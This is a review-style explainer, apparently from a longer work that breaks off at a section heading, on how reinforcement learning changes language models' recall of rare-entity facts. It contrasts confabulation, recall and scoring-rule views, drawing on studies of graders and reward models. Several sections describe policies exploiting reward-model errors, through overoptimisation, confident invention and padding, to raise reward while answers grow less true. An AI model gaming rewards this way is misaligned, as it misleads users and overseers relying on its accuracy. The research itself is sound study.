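# Factual recall about rare entities after reinforcement learning, and why MMLU-style benchmarks miss the losses

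## How models recall rare facts and how reinforcement learning changes their answers

A large language model learns facts during pre-training, the long first stage of its training, in which it learns to predict text from web pages, books and code. Afterwards, it can produce many names, dates and places from its weights alone. Researchers call this parametric knowledge and measure it with closed-book questions, which the model must answer without a search engine or documents. Developers then train the model further, often by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and an algorithm makes the better-scored ones more likely. Rare entities, also called long-tail entities, are people, places and works that seldom appear in training text. A grader may be accurate on famous subjects but inaccurate on obscure ones, and it is not obvious how training against such a grader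 affects the model's answers about rare entities.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked some 200 models for facts about little-known computer scientists, such as a researcher's subfield and one paper she wrote. The most obscure researchers had between 10 and 50 citations. A model may answer correctly, confabulate, or abstain. Confabulating, which most papers call hallucination, means giving a specific false answer as fact, such as a plausible subfield and a paper that does not exist. Abstaining means saying "I don't know" or otherwise declining to answer. Li's score is the share of correct answers, so confabulations and abstentions count as the same miss, although they affect users very differently. Li also warns that refusals in heavily safety-tuned models can hide tens of percentage points of facts that the models could have supplied.

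Confabulations are often less random than they look. For *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics. Llama 3.2 1B produced nine references in political science, eight of which were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3 8B supplied an author called Smith for every topic.

### Why recall depends on frequency

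According to *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), each time a fact appears in the training data, the model assigns it a slightly higher probability, then partly forgets it before the next appearance. Repetition therefore reinforces a birthplace that appears in thousands of documents, while the model mostly forgets one that appears twice. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) write in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that the expected size of the training update from a fact is proportional to the fact's share of the corpus, and that updates from more common material tend to overwrite those from rare facts.

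Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) made the standard measurement of the effect in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They estimated how many pre-training documents could have taught a model the answer to a question by counting the documents that mention both the question's entity and the answer's entity. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?" they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To find the entities, they ran an entity linker, a program that matches stretches of text to entries in a knowledge base, on 2.1 terabytes of text and then on the questions and answers of two datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. This count is only a rough proxy. When the researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful.

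Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were ten thousand. To check whether rare questions are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at human annotators, who were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But the annotators had the background text in front of them, so their accuracy doesn't show how hard the answers are to recall. A second check was more telling. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning either entity alone no longer predicted accuracy, so a famous name in the question helps little when few documents contain the fact itself.

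To test causation, they trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a filtered web corpus called C4. They then took 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts, deleted every relevant document, about 30% of the corpus in all, and trained a second model on the remainder. The second model did much worse on questions that had once had many relevant documents. On rare questions the two models hardly differed, because the first had mostly failed those as well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that documents cause the recall of common facts, and it has less to say about rare ones. (The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general.)

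In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) ran a finer test on OLMo 2, a model family with public training data and intermediate checkpoints. They returned to an early checkpoint, replaced documents that mentioned both entities in a fact the model was about to learn, and repeated that stretch of training. Accuracy on the affected facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above the score from always choosing the most common answer for that type of question. To suppress the learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either entity. Moving co-occurrence documents earlier in training made the models learn facts sooner. Co-occurrence therefore causes some of the learning but not all of it, and documents from before the chosen checkpoint may account for part of the rest.

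Later studies count mentions more accurately. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses sentences where they are called only "the team", so Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, annotated such indirect mentions in English Wikipedia and trained small models on it. The models answered 66% of questions about entities that often occur together and 7.4% of the whole set. They learned more of the frequent facts during training but also forgot them more often. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) avoids the counting problem by inserting invented facts into the training text a known number of times. Accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. Models seemed to learn more slowly in Kandpal and colleagues' data, possibly because a document can mention both entities without stating the fact. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition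 in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the link between frequency and recall also holds across languages and grows stronger as pre-training proceeds.

Model size matters too. Smith and colleagues fitted the quality of recalled references with

quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. On these coefficients a tenfold larger model gains about as much as a topic with more than a thousand times the literature. The fit explains 60% of the variance across 16 models. It is correlational, and one of the researchers co-founded the service that checked the references, though his co-authors carried out the validation of that service without him. Even the largest model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90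 on climate change and 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. Li likewise found that accuracy on obscure facts rises with the logarithm of model size, and that newer models recall no measurably larger share than older ones of the same size.

Kandpal and colleagues interpreted their results to mean that rare facts never make it into the weights, so only bigger models or more data can help. They extrapolated that human-level accuracy on rare questions would require a model with over 10¹⁸ parameters, but the estimate is loose, and their introduction gives 10¹⁵. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt this interpretation for recent large models. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can produce it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, and as recalled if the model can also answer differently worded questions about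 it, in both directions. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% and 63.3% of those encoded facts, respectively. Most of the gap between popular and rare facts therefore came from failing to recall facts that the model had stored, and a later stage of training could in principle narrow or widen it. Small models still had large encoding gaps. Having a Wikipedia article is also a sign of some prominence, so the result may not extend to more obscure entities, such as a computer scientist with ten citations.

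### The training loop

Researchers call the model that undergoes reinforcement learning the policy. In each round it receives a question and samples several answers, which differ because the sampling is random. The grader gives every answer a number, the reward. The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that answers with a better-than-expected reward become more probable and the others less so, and the loop moves on to the next questions. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) takes the average of the sampled group as the expectation, and scores answer i by its advantage

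Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older method, trains a second network to predict the reward and limits how far a single update can move the policy. Choosing PPO over GRPO seems to matter little for factual recall. In *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.4% on Natural Questions with either method.

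Suppose the policy samples eight answers about the obscure computer scientist, of which one is right, five are confabulations and two are "I don't know". If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, the average is 0.125, and training makes both the abstentions and the confabulations less likely. If "I don't know" gets 0.5, the average is 0.25, and training makes both the abstentions and the right answer more likely. If the grader mistakenly rewards one of the confabulations, that confabulation also becomes more likely. If all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the reward. This will happen often on unfamiliar questions, which are those the untrained model mostly gets wrong when sampled, provided that the grader is accurate and abstention gets no reward. Many, but not all, unfamiliar questions concern rare entities.

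Left alone, the loop can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as. Most set-ups therefore subtract a KL penalty from the reward, so that training maximises

E[r] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from those of a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The algorithm computes the penalty only on the training questions, so nothing directly keeps the policy close to the starting model on other questions, which cover nearly all rare entities.

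In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply the answer, and the model learns to reproduce it even if it would never have given that answer itself. Reinforcement learning can only promote answers that the model already samples, but unlike fine-tuning, it also makes bad answers less likely. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on Natural Questions from 21.4% to 23.7%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 34.1%. On PopQA, which covers rarer entities, the two methods raised the score from 17.0% to nearly the same level (22.1% and 22.3%, respectively).

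### Who grades the answers

The simplest way to grade a model's answers is to match their text against an answer key, which lists the accepted answers to each question. This can mark a correct answer wrong if its wording is unexpected, so Yang and colleagues had a language model compare meanings. In a check of 200 outputs against human annotators, the grading model never accepted an answer that the humans had rejected.

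A reference-free judge is a language model that grades an answer to a question without access to the reference answer. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters against an answer key, several reference-free judges and a judge that was given the reference answer. Each reference-free judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and the answer was rewarded if that probability exceeded a chosen threshold. At the default threshold of 0.5, one judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones (false acceptances). Raising the threshold causes false rejections, in which correct answers go unrewarded. For example, the judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, which was too low for a reward at the strictest threshold of 0.98.

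Developers train a reward model to score answers, typically on comparisons in which people have marked the better of two responses. Badhe and colleagues describe the usual reward model as narrow, meaning that its training set is small and weighted heavily towards common material. When a question is about an obscure bridge or a minor poet, such a model may have little to judge the answer by except its tone, length and plausibility. Badhe and colleagues' survey predicts that this will lead to hedging, abstention and generic answers, though it might also reward confident invention. Which of these a policy learns presumably depends on how the reward model scores a plausible falsehood against an admission of ignorance.

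### Three views of what happens to rare facts

Developers often track a model's knowledge with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and usually report the results as one average score. The model picks from listed answers, so it never has to produce a rare name unaided.

According to the confabulation view, a grader that cannot check obscure answers rewards convincing made-up ones, so the model learns to produce more of them. According to the recall view, rewarding correct answers makes facts already in the weights easier to produce, including some rare ones. According to the scoring-rule view, the rewards for a wrong answer and for "I don't know" determine whether the model guesses, regardless of which facts it has stored.

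Part of the disagreement is about the grader. Yang and colleagues and *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) both report that recall improved when the reward depended on the correct answer. It is unclear whether the improvement survives a grader that lacks the answer, or whether it reaches entities that the policy almost never gets right. On the scoring-rule view, a better-informed grader may not change much if the rewards stay the same. In Yue and Vance's scheme, a right answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.5, so guessing had a higher expected score than abstaining only where the model was right more than half the time. If abstention scores 0, guessing has the higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right, even with a perfect answer key.

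The views also differ over what has happened when a correct answer disappears. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 samples. After training with a strict reference-free judge, it said "I don't know". Yue and Vance then blocked those words to obtain a forced answer, the one a model gives when it cannot abstain, and the model said Rome again. This test does not establish whether answers about much rarer entities would also return, since the model had known this one perfectly before training.

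## The view that a reward which cannot check rare facts teaches confabulation

On the confabulation view, training against a grader that cannot check obscure answers makes convincing falsehoods more common. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a reward model that scores false claims as true can lead the policy to make more of them. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, attribute the problem to rewards that favour long, detailed answers, because each extra detail could be wrong.

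Badhe and colleagues argue that reward models trained mostly on common material impose an "alignment tax" on rare knowledge. They predict hedging, abstention, generic answers and refusals of harmless questions about obscure subjects, none of which is confabulation. They say the policy hedges or abstains to avoid the penalty for a wrong answer. This explanation only works if the grader imposes that penalty, which it fails to do under the confabulation view.

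Badhe and colleagues give no figures for recall of rare entities before and after such training. Most of the seven works they cite at this point are about reinforcement learning from human feedback in general, such as how to train a helpful assistant, why a policy's answers lose diversity, and how training amplifies majority preferences. The idea that such training reduces recall of rare entities is so far a plausible hypothesis.

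### Why a policy would exploit errors about rare entities

A reward model only approximates the judgement developers care about, so if a policy trains against it for long enough, the reward can keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The scores that the smaller models gave the policies' answers kept climbing, while the large model's scores rose and then fell.

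Such a reward is likely to teach confabulation about rare entities because the grader makes more mistakes about them and the policy gives it fewer right answers to reward. Suppose that on famous subjects the policy is right 80% of the time, and the grader accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. About 97% of the accepted answers are then right. On obscure subjects, suppose the policy is right 10% of the time and the grader, which can only judge plausibility, accepts 60% of specific answers, whether right or wrong. Only 10% of the accepted answers are then right, and the reward doesn't favour them over confabulations. The grader's mistakes also won't be random. If it tends to accept answers with a full name and an exact date, the policy will drift towards giving full names and exact dates.

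Even if the grader were as accurate on obscure subjects as on famous ones, accepting 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, about half of the answers it rewarded on obscure subjects would still be false, because the policy produces so many false answers. Training would favour the right answer on balance, since a given right answer is far more likely to be rewarded than a given wrong one. But a particular confabulation that the grader accepted every time would be rewarded as much as the right answer.

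*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well reward models judge facts. It used 475 factual prompts from real conversations between people and chatbots. For each prompt, the reward model scored four answers, only one of which was accurate. Some of the inaccurate answers came from models told to include subtle errors. The highest-ranked reward models gave the accurate answer the top score for 67% to 87% of the prompts, compared with 25% for random picking, and preferred an inaccurate answer for the rest.

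Those figures probably overstate how well the reward models judge answers about rare entities. Malik and colleagues had two language models label each answer independently, and kept only the labels on which both agreed. Two such judges are more likely to disagree, or to make the same mistake, when the subject is obscure. Each reward model also gets a single factuality score, not broken down by how well known the subject is.

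In a second test, more relevant to rare entities, the same researchers had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 sampled answers to each question in several standard test sets. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with how well it chose overall, but less strongly with how well it chose on the rarer entities in PopQA. General skill at judging answers may not carry over well to obscure facts. However, results on PopQA also correlated weakly with results on the other test sets, so the cause may lie in PopQA itself.

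### The blind guess

Kang and colleagues offer an explanation for why a reward model would overrate answers about unfamiliar subjects rather than underrate them, and it applies to policies as well. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on questions from TriviaQA and MMLU. For TriviaQA, they measured how unfamiliar each question was by sampling 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counting the wrong ones.

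On familiar questions, the pre-trained model already associates the question with its answer, and fine-tuning can build on this association. On unfamiliar questions there is little to build on. The model can still reduce its training loss, however, by learning which kind of response does best on unfamiliar questions as a group. Kang and colleagues call this response an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

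P_unf(y) = argmin over P(y) of Σ L(P(y), sᵢ).

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the supervision for example i (a target answer or a reward function), and L is the loss. P(y) is a distribution over responses that does not depend on the question. The hypothesis is that a fine-tuned model defaults to P_unf whenever it is given an unfamiliar question, including questions not in its training data.

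In one supervised fine-tuning run on MMLU, the correct letters for familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, while the target for every unfamiliar question was B or C, half the time each. The fine-tuned model still favoured the right letter on familiar test questions, but as the questions became less familiar its predictions approached half B and half C. On TriviaQA, the researchers fine-tuned the model with "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar training questions, and it gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they scattered the same number of "I don't know" labels at random over the training set, the model abstained at much the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions, which shows that the pattern depended on which examples carried the label.

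The hypothesis also held for reinforcement learning. There, the blind guess is whichever response earns the highest average reward across unfamiliar questions, so it depends on how much reward the grader gives for abstaining.

The experiment on reward models bears most directly on the confabulation view. Kang and colleagues trained two reward models to output 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a false one. For both models, half of the familiar training examples were correct. The unfamiliar examples were all correct for the first model and all false for the second. As test inputs became less familiar, the first model's scores moved towards 1 even for false answers, and the second's moved towards 0 even for correct ones. So a reward model also makes a blind guess about unfamiliar subjects, and its training labels determine whether it gives high scores to confabulations or low scores to correct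 answers.

The two errors are not equally harmful. In their main experiment, Kang and colleagues trained policies to write biographies and summarise the plots of books and films, with a reward of +2 for each correct fact and −3 for each false one. Omitting a fact scores zero, so including it raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. A detail with a 20% chance of being true has an expected reward of −2, so an accurate grader would teach the policy to drop it. A reward model that puts the chance at 80% would give +1 on average, and the policy would learn to include such details. If the reward model instead underrates a true detail, the policy learns to omit it, which adds no falsehoods but may reduce recall.

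One experiment tested how much overrating matters in practice by comparing two reward models trained on responses to the same prompts. The standard one learned from responses by GPT-3.5, a larger and better-informed model. The conservative one learned from responses by Llama 2 7B, which was also the base model for both reward models and the policies. FActScore, a program that splits a text into single facts and checks them against retrieved documents, supplied the labels for both. Llama 2 7B is mostly wrong when it writes about something it does not know, so the conservative reward model learned to connect unfamiliar claims with low scores. GPT-3.5 often states true facts that Llama 2 7B cannot verify, so the standard reward model was trained on many unfamiliar claims with high scores. On new samples about unfamiliar subjects, the standard reward model greatly overestimated the reward, while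 the conservative one did not.

The researchers then trained policies against each reward model with PPO, starting from a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. These are the average shares of true facts in their answers:

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning only | Then RL with the standard reward model | Then RL with the conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
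| Book and film plots | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

Training with the standard reward model still improved on supervised fine-tuning in both tasks, although people often have this result in mind when they say that a poor reward model teaches confabulation. The harm was a smaller gain, about a third of the conservative reward model's on biographies and about a quarter on plots. These are averages over familiar and unfamiliar subjects, so they do not rule out a loss on the least familiar ones. But they are evidence against the stronger view that training with a reward model that overrates unfamiliar claims must make a policy less truthful.

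Using the conservative reward model did not seem to reduce the number of true facts either. The resulting policy produced about as many as the policy trained with the standard reward model, and at least as many as the supervised model, while producing far fewer false ones at every level of unfamiliarity. Some of the improvement came from vaguer answers. When asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the supervised model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. The conservative policy described the show only as a series of short films featuring puppets, and Kang and colleagues marked "short films" as false.

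The standard reward model overrated unfamiliar claims because its training examples came from a model that knew more than it did, not because it had seen a narrower range of subjects. Both reward models learned from the same prompts. Adding obscure people and places to a reward model's training set may therefore not fix the problem, and could make it worse if the example answers come from a much better-informed writer. Consistent with this, Malik and colleagues found that in their PPO runs, reward models built on a different base model from the policy's often failed to improve the policy, even when they scored well on the benchmark. But they measured average performance over nine varied tasks, and a mismatch in knowledge is only one possible explanation.

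### Rewards for length and detail

Kang and colleagues trained their reward models to judge facts, but most developers train theirs for general helpfulness. Lin and colleagues studied how this affects factual accuracy. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers, then used the resulting model to judge how well its own answers followed instructions. They trained the model on these judgements with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer in a pair and lowers that of the worse one. The researchers treat DPO as a substitute for PPO and GRPO, although it uses a fixed set of pairs instead of repeatedly sampling and grading answers.

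An automatic evaluator preferred the new model's answers about 73% of the time, so users would probably have welcomed the change. The model's biographies of 183 people became about 20% longer. The average number of correct claims in a biography rose from 21.1 to 24.6, and the number of false ones from 26.8 to 35.0. The training therefore added about twelve claims to the average biography, roughly 70% of them false. Llama-2-Chat, which Meta trained from the same base model on its own proprietary data, averaged 43.6 false claims.

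A policy can thus both recall more and confabulate more, and a test that counts only correct facts would score this as an improvement. The damage also depended on the task, since the same training raised the share of correct facts from 38.6% to 41.6% on a broader set of factual instructions. The damage may be greater for biographies because they call for dates, places and job titles, which are easy to make up and hard for a judge to check without documents.

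A smaller experiment in the same paper supports Kang and colleagues' point about well-informed examples. Lin and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B access to retrieved documents, which made its biographies much more accurate, and then used DPO to train the model without retrieval to prefer these biographies to its own. Wrong facts per biography rose from 23.7 to 34.9, apparently because the model learned to sound well informed by imitating better-informed answers. When the pairs consisted only of the model's own biographies, with FActScore used to choose the more accurate one, the trained model averaged 20.7 wrong facts.

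*FLAME* offers only one comparison between a rare entity and a well-known one. For Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the model trained for helpfulness wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the model before that training kept its answer short. For Ji Sung, a well-known actor, both wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies. The confabulation view predicts this pattern, but two people are far too few to establish it.

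### Right answers with false reasoning

Graders can also reward falsehoods even when they judge every answer correctly. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the reward usually depends only on the final answer. If that answer is right, training reinforces everything that came before it, including any false claims. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that places Mount Everest in Arizona, retracts the claim, and then correctly gives Mount Everest as its answer.

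They trained six open models, including four from the Qwen3 family, with GRPO on about 3,600 questions at a time. Some runs used TriviaQA. Others used QuALITY, a set of questions about articles and short books whose text the researchers had first added to the models' training. From answers that had earned a reward, they extracted false claims in the reasoning, with GPT-4.1-mini checking each claim against web sources or the original text. Then they turned each claim into a multiple-choice question with the falsehood among the options, and defined its memorization score as

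m(h) = average recall of h after the update − recall of h just before it,

where h is the false claim and recall means choosing it. For comparison, they collected false claims from the models' answers to questions that were never part of the training. Recall of the rewarded claims rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, against 0.17 for the comparison claims. The increase was larger on QuALITY (5.66 points) than on TriviaQA (4.01), and it appeared in all six models.

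The reward had other effects that matter for confabulation:

- The models memorized false claims that they had retracted in their reasoning almost as strongly as those they had let stand.
- When one of the options was "none of the above", the models chose it less often after the update, by 7.23 points on average.
- Most of the runs had no KL penalty, and adding a small one on QuALITY lowered the memorization score by only half a point.
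- A second pass through the training questions did not erase the claims.

The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, where the policy had sampled few right answers. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that GRPO's scaling causes this. If one answer in a group of eight is right, it receives an advantage of about 2.6. If six are right, each receives about 0.6. Training therefore reinforces a lone right answer most strongly, along with any false claims that led up to it. The result is relevant to rare entities because questions about them should often get few right answers. However, Atmakuru and Goyal grouped questions by difficulty, not by the rarity of their subjects.

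Choosing a falsehood from a list is easier than generating it, and Atmakuru and Goyal warn that their scores do not measure how often a model would produce the claim in free text. As a closer measure, they tracked the probability that the models assigned to the false claims when given only the original question. After the update, this probability rose sharply for rewarded claims, with no comparable rise for the others. The same training also improved the models' accuracy on new questions, by about 3% on TriviaQA and 9% on QuALITY over two passes. The models evidently got better at answering questions while they absorbed false claims about other things, so their accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

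### The missing test with common entities

If the confabulation view is right, training a policy against a reward model trained only on well-known entities should increase false answers more for rare entities than for common ones. Testing this would take two reward models that differ only in whether their training data includes rare entities, and a count of right answers, confabulations and abstentions at each level of popularity. None of the experiments above has this design. Kang and colleagues varied who wrote the example answers and kept the prompts fixed, Lin and colleagues used a general judge of helpfulness, and Atmakuru and Goyal rewarded right final answers, whatever the subject.

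Kang and colleagues also sorted questions by unfamiliarity, not rarity. It is reasonable to expect their results to extend to rare entities, since these produce more unfamiliar questions. But a policy might also respond to rarity itself. For example, it could learn to answer confidently, or to apologize, when a name is unusual, even if it can recall the fact. An analysis by unfamiliarity would miss such losses because it would class those facts as familiar.

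### Rewards that check the facts

If models confabulate because graders cannot check rare facts, giving graders access to evidence should fix the problem. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* using five published factuality methods. Each method uses an answer key or retrieved documents at some point to decide which answers to promote. One is the remedy from *FLAME*, which adds pairs chosen for factual accuracy to the usual pairs chosen for helpfulness. The researchers first tried each method in its original setting and could not fully reproduce any of the published results. They then applied all five to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared them on the same tests.

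One of these was a sample of 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA. The starting model answered only 3.4% of them correctly, so nearly all were unfamiliar to it. In the table below, the share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of right answers and abstentions.

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.4% | 81.2% | 15.4% | 18.1% |
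| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 11.7% | 21.5% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 15.5% | 17.1% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 14.6% | 18.0% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 53.4% | 8.9% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 4.9% |

No method significantly increased the number of right answers over the starting model. FactGRPO and FAITH produced 18 and 15 more right answers per thousand questions, but also 380 and 797 more wrong ones. A score that counted only right answers would have ranked these two first.

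FAITH and FactGRPO were both meant to make models more truthful, and both had access to evidence. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards encourage length, format or brevity. FAITH's supervised stage trains on short reference answers, and its grader accepts any answer whose text appears within the reference, so the model replies in a word or two and never abstains. FactGRPO scores a response mainly by S / (1 + T), where T is the number of claims in the response and S is the number that the evidence supports. A true but irrelevant claim raises this score as much as a relevant one, and 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies contained such padding. However, padding was about as common with the other methods that produce long answers, so this reward may not be the cause.

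The SimpleQA results should not be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. Each method begins with a supervised stage, and the stage after it changed accuracy on the short questions by no more than 0.7 points. Amatya and colleagues think the supervised stage had already fixed the form and length of the answers. They trained each model only once, updated only a small set of added weights, and gave FactGRPO a tenth of its published training steps. Their results are good evidence that these methods are less dependable than the original papers suggest, but they do not show that a grader with access to evidence cannot work.

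Retrieving evidence also introduces errors, because a true claim for which the search finds no support gets the same label as a false one. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results, the measured share of supported claims fell by about twenty points. They also labelled 300 claims by hand to test VeriScore, the search-based checker they used for long answers. Where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. So its mistakes were mostly false rejections, which are probably more common for rare entities because there is less to find about them. Training against a checker like this should discourage confabulation, but it may also teach a model to leave out obscure facts that it can recall, which is closer to the loss that Badhe and colleagues describe.

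## The view that reinforcement learning makes stored facts easier to recall

According to the recall view, reinforcement learning with an accurate grader makes a model produce stored facts more often without adding new ones. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro recalled a smaller share of its stored facts about rare entities than about popular ones, so recall might improve most for rare entities.

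The best evidence for this view comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained three open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on closed-book questions. They designed the experiment so that neither reasoning nor memorised answers could explain an improvement. They prompted the models to reply with a single entity and no reasoning. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, graded the replies, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. To keep the training facts out of the tests, the researchers searched for training questions similar to the test questions and used Qwen2.5-72B to judge whether any asked for the same fact. They removed the test questions that had a match, which were 310 of the 3,610 in Natural Questions and 322 of the 9,011 in PopQA.

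They trained and tested each model on each dataset separately. These are the percentages of right answers before and after training:

| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

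Accuracy rose substantially on every dataset except SimpleQA, whose writers chose questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Apart from SimpleQA, the gains carried over when the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, also improved, from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions.

The PopQA result is the most relevant to rare entities, but it is hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues do not break it down by entity popularity, so the gain could come mostly from better-known entities. Supervised fine-tuning also came within two points of reinforcement learning on PopQA for all three models. PopQA questions cover a small number of relations, such as author or genre, and the overlap filter keeps a test question whose answer also appears in training if the entity differs. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning which answers are common for each relation.

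The grader may also have exaggerated the gains. Human annotators accepted 56 of 100 answers from before training and 64 of 100 from after, a rise of 8 points. The grader accepted 45 and 59 of the same answers, a rise of 14. It rejected more right answers before training, perhaps because the trained models phrased theirs more clearly. Two samples of 100 are too small to show how much of the overall gain came from this difference in grading.

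### From low probability to first place

Yang and colleagues measured accuracy with greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next word. A right answer with a 10% probability may then never appear if a wrong answer has 30%. Taking the most common of 32 sampled answers hardly helps, because the wrong answer is still the most common.

To test whether training had added new answers or only made existing ones more likely, the researchers counted a question as solved if any of k samples was right. On Natural Questions, one or two samples from a trained model solved about as many questions as 16 or 32 from the untrained model. With 256 samples, the untrained model had nearly caught up, and the pattern was similar on TriviaQA and PopQA. Training had mostly taken right answers that had low probability and made them the most likely. However, 256 attempts allow lucky guesses,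 especially when a question has few plausible answers, so the test overstates how much the untrained model knew.

The researchers then took the test questions that the untrained model had failed under greedy decoding and drew 128 samples for each. The more often the right answer appeared in the samples, the more likely the trained model was to give it:

| Right answers in 128 samples before training | Share of failed questions answered correctly after training |
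|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

None of these facts had appeared in training, so the model had not simply learned the answers. It seems to have become better at recalling stored facts in general. But this analysis starts from questions the model had failed, so it does not count answers that training turned from right to wrong. Overall accuracy can rise while a model loses some facts, and rare facts could be among them.

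### Why the hardest training questions helped most

About 18% of the training questions in TriviaQA and Natural Questions had no right answer in 128 samples. Yang and colleagues trained separate models on equally large sets of easy, intermediate and hard questions. Training on the hardest questions alone produced 83% of the gain from the full dataset, even though a model earns no reward on a question until it samples a right answer. Questions with 3 to 64 right samples produced 70% of the gain, and those with 65 or more produced 31%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the groups must have taught the models some of the same skill.

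The model could learn from even the hardest questions because it can miss a question in all 128 samples and still have some chance of answering it correctly. If a model gives the right answer 1% of the time, there is a 28% chance that all 128 samples will be wrong. During training, the model sampled five answers to each question in each of eight passes, for a total of 40 attempts. At a probability of 1%, it had about a one-in-three chance of being right at least once. GRPO then strongly reinforced the lone right answer. As recall improved in general, right answers to the remaining questions also became more likely.

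The same arithmetic suggests that this stops working when the right answer is very unlikely. If the model has a 0.1% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, its chance of producing a right answer in 40 attempts is only about 4%. Some facts about rare entities will be likely enough for training to find, while others will be too unlikely or missing from the weights altogether.

Atmakuru and Goyal's models also learned false claims from their own reasoning during training. Yang and colleagues' models wrote no reasoning, so it is unclear whether models that reason at length would get the same gains without also learning false claims.

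### Training on rare facts and testing on common ones

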